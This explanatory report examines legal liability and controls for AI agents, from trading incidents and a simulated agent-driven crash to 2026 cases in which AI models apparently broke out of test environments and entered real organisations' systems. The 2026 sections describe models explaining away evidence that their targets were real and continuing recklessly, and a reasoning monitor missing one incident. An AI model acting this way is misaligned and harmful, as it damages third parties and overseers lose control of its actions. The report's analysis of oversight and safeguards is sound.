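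She is right about agents that trade continuously. Robinhood plans a feature that would let its agents research and trade around the clock, and few customers would read every order. But much of what small investors ask for is not urgent. Someone whose agent adjusts a retirement portfolio once a month loses almost nothing by taking a minute to read the order, and might catch a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's.

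Requiring the owner's approval may help the market in a panic, because it slows agents down. If 10,000 agents try to sell and each has to wait for its owner, the orders will arrive over hours. Some owners will be asleep and others will refuse. The same delay could cost a customer money if the price keeps falling.

Brokers that offer AI agents should decide in advance which events justify using a kill switch and who may order it. The engineers at Knight Capital and the staff of the Tokyo Stock Exchange both lost minutes because they were unsure whether to stop trading. A customer's disconnect button stops only one agent. The broker could presumably cut off every agent on its platform, but that might strand customers in the middle of a strategy, for example after an agent had bought one share and before it had sold another. An exchange can halt trading in a share, but this affects everyone,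 including people who use no AI.

### When thousands of agents sell together

Breeden also warned that agents could follow one another and do the same thing at the same time, much faster than earlier systems. Many of them run on the same few models. Adoni looked at ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect an agent, and nine allow Claude.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested what this might lead to. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek a position in one share and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. They did the same in response to a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the technology company Emulex's value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

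Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents behaved like these models. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market every time. Each agent sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies never started in 300 runs with a headline. In a separate test without a fake headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 per cent, about the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3 per cent.

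Human investors also fell for the Emulex hoax, so the models were not unusually easy to fool, but their decisions were unusually uniform and fast. Wang and Saxena cite other research with similar results, including a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Some evidence suggests that agents may not all trade alike. Adoni wrote that AI models trading real money in public contests made wildly different decisions, even with the same instructions. Real customers also give their agents different goals. Agents may therefore disagree on an ordinary day but still all sell the stock of a company accused of fraud. The simulation's results depend on how much of the market the agents make up, and it did not include Claude, the model that most of the brokers allow.

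AI agents still make up a tiny share of the real market. Robinhood's agentic accounts hold $250 million, about 6 per cent of the value of the single futures order that preceded the 2010 flash crash. Selling $250 million of stock would hardly affect the share price of the largest companies, but it could overwhelm trading in a small company's shares.

Suppose 10,000 customers each hold 100 $10 shares in a small company. About 250,000 of its shares normally change hands in a day. A worrying but honest news report appears, and every customer's AI agent sells within a minute. Together they offer a million shares, or four days' normal trading, and the price collapses.

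It is hard to find anyone to blame for this:

- Each customer had an agent sell $1,000 of shares after bad news, which is a normal thing to do.
- Each order was small enough to pass any sensible check by the broker.
- The developer's model gave each customer a defensible answer. Selling early would have been a good decision for any one of them if the others had waited.
- The news report was accurate.

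If the report had been a hoax, its writer could be guilty of fraud, but that would not help the customers much if nobody could find the writer. As in the 2010 crash, the damage comes from the combined effect of the orders. No single party is careless or dishonest, so a law that depends on finding one will hold nobody liable, and contracts that make each customer responsible for their own agent leave nobody responsible for the combined damage.

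The developer and the broker know more about that total than the customers do. A developer can test how its model reacts to alarming headlines, and could warn brokers if it nearly always sells. A broker can count how many of its agentic accounts are selling the same share, and could slow those orders down. That would be hard to reconcile with its duty of best execution, since customers at the back of the queue would receive a lower price. Customers of a rival broker could also sell ahead of them. A common rule for all brokers would avoid that unfairness.

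In the simulation, two controls prevented both kinds of damage: an automatic halt that froze orders without waiting for the model's response, and a hard loss limit enforced outside the model. Loss limits need careful design, since small investors' stop-loss orders added to the selling in 2010. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a halt of this kind. None of the seven with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These were research projects, not brokers' products, but Wang and Saxena point out that people who build agents copy such designs.

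## Do the trading cases fit AI agents outside financial markets?

When a customer's AI agent buys shares, the order has to pass through a broker, which can check it and keeps a record. Most jobs people give AI agents, such as writing and installing software, ordering supplies and gathering information from the internet, involve no broker. If an agent does damage in one of these jobs, there may be no company in the middle that could have stopped it.

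### What made blame workable in trading

The SEC settled with Knight Capital within fifteen months of the error. It could do this because five things existed before anything went wrong:

- Knight was a registered firm with detailed legal duties.
- Its orders had to pass a gatekeeper that could block them. In this case the gatekeeper was Knight itself, as a broker.
- Time-stamped records showed what its router had sent.
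- The loss was a sum of money.
- The SEC had standing powers to investigate and penalise the firm, and did not have to wait for a victim to sue.

Other kinds of work have some of these features but rarely all of them:

| | Writing code for a company | Buying goods | Acting on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed firms | Usually none | Banks and card companies | Usually none |
| Gatekeeper | The company's own approval process, if it has one | The bank, for payments only | Nobody who sees every action |
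| Records | Usually good | Receipts and payment records | Scattered among many websites |
| Loss in money | Sometimes | Usually | Often not |
| Regulator | Few with powers over ordinary software | Consumer protection agencies | Depends on the harm |

Buying goods is the AI agent task most like trading. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to order ten chairs at $80 each, and it orders 100. The receipt shows what happened, the extra cost is $7,200, and a $1,000 limit on the card would have blocked the purchase. If the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake, the café would probably have to honour the order. The court in the Quoine case similarly treated the disputed trades as binding.

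Companies that write software usually keep a history of every change and can require a second person to approve a change before customers receive it. But the harm is harder to measure than a trading loss if an AI agent's code deletes records or leaves a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

The trading cases fit agents on the open internet worst. An agent may visit hundreds of websites, and each site's operator sees only what the agent does there. The nearest thing to a broker is the company that runs the model on its servers, since every step the agent takes depends on those servers. But a broker can check an order against a numerical limit, while the company may be unable to tell whether a database's owner has agreed to let the agent open it. If people download a model and run it on their own machines, its developer can't see what the agent does.

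The victims also differ in what they agreed to. Everyone who traded with Knight had chosen to use a market with known rules about mistaken trades, but someone whose server an agent breaks into hasn't agreed to anything.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

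Anthropic had asked the models to break into a fictional target as an exercise. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that was not its target.

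Anthropic's records were better than those in most trading cases because they included what the models wrote while reasoning, but nobody read them in time. The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic didn't find it until July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic missed the January incident in its first search because it had overlooked a set of records.

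The other four features were mostly missing. The configuration of the test environment was the only barrier between the models and the internet, with no independent gatekeeper as a backup. The July report puts no monetary value on the damage. No licence required either company to have particular controls before it ran such tests.

Anthropic's runs were slow enough that somebody watching could have stopped them. Each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, whereas Knight's engineers had 45 minutes to find the fault.

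### Whom did Anthropic blame?

In July Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures. It attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and thought both companies could have checked more carefully, but it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It named no employee and cited its "blameless postmortem culture", the practice of studying a failure without punishing those involved.

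By September 2026, Anthropic had changed its view of the models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it found two faults in their behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the systems were real, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could do harm. One model, Opus 4.7, recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

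Anthropic also restarted another model, Mythos 5, from points in the original record and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behavior did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied only on what its models had written to make strong claims in July about what they believed. This gives courts another reason to be careful with an agent's written reasoning.

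The September findings are legally worse for Anthropic than those of July, even though blaming the model may sound like an excuse because a model cannot pay for the damage. Anthropic shared responsibility for the set-up with Irregular, but it trained the models itself. It also acknowledged that it had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models and had published descriptions of them, which would make it harder to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

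Another such incident would be even easier to foresee, because Anthropic has recreated the conditions in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models were in about 30 per cent. These results put Anthropic in the position of a trading firm that has received a warning from an exchange.

A company that investigates itself has a reason to be lenient, although Anthropic's second report was harsher than its first. Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, interview its staff and examine its records.

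*AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident an unprecedented event involving state-of-the-art capabilities. That may be accurate, but a defendant would also stress how new the event was if liability depended on foreseeability.

Responsibility is less clear in an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute was testing Mythos 5 without the model's usual safeguards and had deliberately given it internet access. The model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic was only the developer, and the operator was a government body whose job is to test whether such models are safe.

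### Where the inquiries stand

The European Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

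The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers had questioned in October whether the Act covers internal research. If it does not, a company could face stricter rules for a product it sells than for a more dangerous model it is still testing.

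The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). On 15 October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the demands came amid growing public concern about the risks of the most advanced AI models. The subpoenas request evidence and do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. The FTC's consumer protection powers are also poorly suited to incidents in which the known victims were organisations rather than the companies' own customers.

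### What English law would ask

On 7 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI. The UKJT is a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its job is to explain how existing law would probably apply, not to recommend changes, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes. The statement does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the panel's earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

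If a contract covers the harm, it will usually determine who pays. Otherwise, in most cases, the victim will have to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss.

The UKJT expects a developer's liability to depend partly on how specialised the software is. A company that makes a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose language model will probably not be liable for a use that it could not foresee or that others had not tested sufficiently. Similarly, in the trading cases, Jitesh Thakkar had more reason to ask about a feature he built for one customer than the maker of a general trading program would have had.

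A company that builds a product on someone else's model may have to compensate its own customers without being able to recover the money from the model's developer. A&O Shearman calls such companies the "squeezed middle".

When an AI system causes harm by acting autonomously, the UKJT thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the operator or both would be liable, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The words "of the kind" mean that a victim would not have to show that anybody foresaw the particular act. The Singapore judges in Quoine took a similar view of programmers. In Anthropic's case, the models' task was to break into a computer, so breaking into the wrong one was surely a foreseeable kind of act.

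The statement treats deliberate misuse differently. A developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its model, just as someone who makes a knife is not generally liable for a stabbing. The developer might be liable if the model was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison with knives is as strong as the UKJT suggests, because misuse of a powerful model could do far more widespread harm.

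Vicarious liability can make an employer liable for an employee's careless use of AI, but not for what the AI itself does. Non-delegable duties are an important exception in practice, although they are legally separate from vicarious liability. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), some organisations owe duties of protection that they cannot hand over to anyone else. A hospital that used a faulty diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient even if it had chosen and supervised the tool carefully. It could then seek a contribution from the developer.

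English courts can also help victims who lack evidence. If a defendant failed to keep records of what its system did, a court may draw conclusions in the victim's favour. If several parties each broke a duty of care and contributed to the same harm, the victim may not have to prove that any one of them was essential to it. That rule would not have helped the customers in the earlier example of 10,000 agents selling the same share, because nobody was careless.

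### An airline and its chatbot

Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI. The best known is probably *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt flew to Toronto after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting the ticket, even after the trip. Another page on the airline's website said they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused a refund.

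Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

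The legal academic Steve Hedley pointed out that this was a low-level decision with a superficial analysis of the problem (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Rivers had no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not consider how much testing would have been reasonable. The case was also easy in some ways, because Moffatt knew which company to sue, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and could calculate the loss from the fares. Someone harmed by an unknown agent on the internet might have none of these advantages.

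Still, the case is useful against any company that tries to treat its software as a separate party. The UKJT agrees that a court would probably hold a business to its chatbot's statements if the business presented the chatbot as speaking for it.

### California bars one defence

Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred an argument much like the one Rivers saw in Air Canada's case. Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law's definition of AI is wide enough to include at least some trading algorithms. Labour unions supported the bill, while the trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

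The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It doesn't create a new right to sue, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Suppose an accountant's AI agent deletes a client's files. The accountant can no longer argue that the agent did it by itself, but can still argue that nobody could have expected the deletion, or that the client gave the agent the wrong instructions. Defendants can therefore still argue unforeseeability when an agent's actions are surprising, which is when its autonomy matters most.

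The Hugging Face incident may provide an early test. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on AB 316 and California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

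The part of the computer crime law that LASST cites applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission, so the case raises the same difficulty as spoofing by an AI agent. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it leaves open what anyone at OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Even if this is true, a court might decide that knowing an agent is dangerous differs from knowing that it is entering Hugging Face's systems.

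AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is not Hugging Face, so OpenAI may argue that the section does not apply.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability but scrapped it, as Ashurst's *AI* notes. It has instead updated its rules on defective products with Directive 2024/2853, which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply the directive to products that go on sale or into use after 9 December 2026.

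Under the directive, victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume the defect or the causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates they control.

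These considerable advantages apply only to a limited range of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, not for financial loss alone. Property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes do not count.

The directive could apply if a defective agent wiped someone's family photographs. It would not help an investor whose agent made a bad trade, or a company whose systems an agent broke into. It also would not normally cover a model its developer was still testing and had not supplied to anyone. It would therefore have done little or nothing for the organisations affected in 2026.

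Britain's rules on defective products are narrower. They generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product, such as a car, though the Law Commission is reviewing this.

### Is existing law enough?

One argument for leaving the law alone is that people build agents, choose their tasks and decide what they can access, so a court can ask whether those people took reasonable care without ruling on the agent's intent. David McIlwaine, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, said the UKJT had rejected the idea that AI had created a legal vacuum. Flexible rules can also keep up with technology that changes every few months, while a detailed statute might soon be obsolete.

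Publicity should make negligence easier to prove. In early 2026, a developer could perhaps have argued that nobody expected a model to leave a test and attack a stranger. After the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, that argument will be much weaker. A court can also reduce victims' damages if they were partly at fault, for example because they ignored warnings or let an agent carry on after its first errors. Under a general rule that developers always pay, customers would need some other incentive to be careful.

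An example illustrates the case against applying the trading cases to AI agents outside financial markets. Suppose a small web design business in England uses an agent to look for new customers, and the agent breaks into the websites of 200 shops. Each shop spends £2,000 on repairs, for a total of £400,000.

The shops had no contract with the business. English law generally allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss only if the two sides had a "special relationship", as CMS's *UKJT consultation* and the law firm Bristows explain. The shops might find another legal basis for a claim, but the business may be unable to pay them. The developer of the model could argue that it could not have foreseen this use. No shop would sensibly pay an expert to examine a language model for the sake of £2,000, and some shops may never find out what happened.

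In a financial market, a regulator could have dealt with this. JPMorgan had to pay restitution for its traders' spoofing, though many of the victims could hardly have traced their own small losses. Regulators could also penalise Knight for lacking controls without proving that it owed anyone a duty of care. Under English law, by contrast, the UKJT accepts that if no one is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the victim bears the loss.

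Existing law is probably adequate where the victim is a customer of the business that uses the agent, as Moffatt was. The contract may be unfair, but the customer has somebody to sue and usually a record. The law is much weaker for strangers, especially when the harm consists of many small losses. The UKJT acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous systems without developing the law further.

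### Which trading rules could be copied?

A market access rule for all AI agents would be hard to write, because agents' actions have no equivalent of an order's dollar value. Limits on what an agent can reach are more practical. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify this before each test. Each set of instructions should also state which systems the model may access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these practices, which resemble the checks that Knight lacked.

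Such limits make an agent less useful. An agent that can visit only ten approved websites will miss a better price on any other site, and a test without internet access is less realistic. A spending cap has smaller drawbacks, and banks could apply one to any agent that buys things.

Outside finance, a kill switch can stop further harm but may not undo what the agent has done. A trading firm can cancel its open orders and then trade out of its position, but data that an agent has published can't be taken back from people who have already seen it. The switch therefore has to work before the harm is done. Anthropic now uses software that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

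It is hard to decide what counts as suspicious. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for incidents like the four it had already found. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or nearly 2 per cent, and the search found no further cases as serious. At one minute per flagged record, a person would need more than 17 years without a break to review them all. Anthropic used Claude for the review, but software can also make mistakes. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

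The record-keeping rule is the easiest to copy. An operator could record the agent's instructions, its actions and which version of the model took them. Storage costs money, but the risk to privacy is a bigger problem, since the records may contain users' e-mails, passwords and details of their health. Deleting the records sooner would reduce that risk but might destroy evidence of harm that nobody notices for months. The January incident took about seven months to come to light, so keeping records for at least a year seems reasonable for agents that can act on outside systems.

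A company could also name one person as responsible for what its agents can reach, as the UK's senior managers regime does for parts of a bank. Anthropic's July report described a misunderstanding between two companies, and such misunderstandings are less likely if one person has to confirm that the internet connection is closed. However, people who fear punishment may hide their mistakes. The rule could avoid this by penalising the named person for failing to have the check done, but not for promptly reporting that the check had failed.

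Controls also take staff and time away from other work. Anthropic paused some of its tests, and it paused higher-risk training exercises for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, as part of a wider security effort that began before the incidents came to light. A company of its size can do this, but a five-person firm that builds a booking agent cannot. Rules could therefore depend on what an agent can do. An agent that can run code on other people's systems should have all the controls, whoever owns the agent, while one that only drafts replies for a person to send needs few.

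Licensing would be the hardest part of the trading system to extend. Regulators can keep a list of brokers because nobody else can send orders directly to an exchange, but anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloadable model. Licences might work for the largest developers and companies that run agents on a large scale. For everyone else, it would be more practical to put duties on existing gatekeepers, such as banks that approve payments and companies that rent out computing power.
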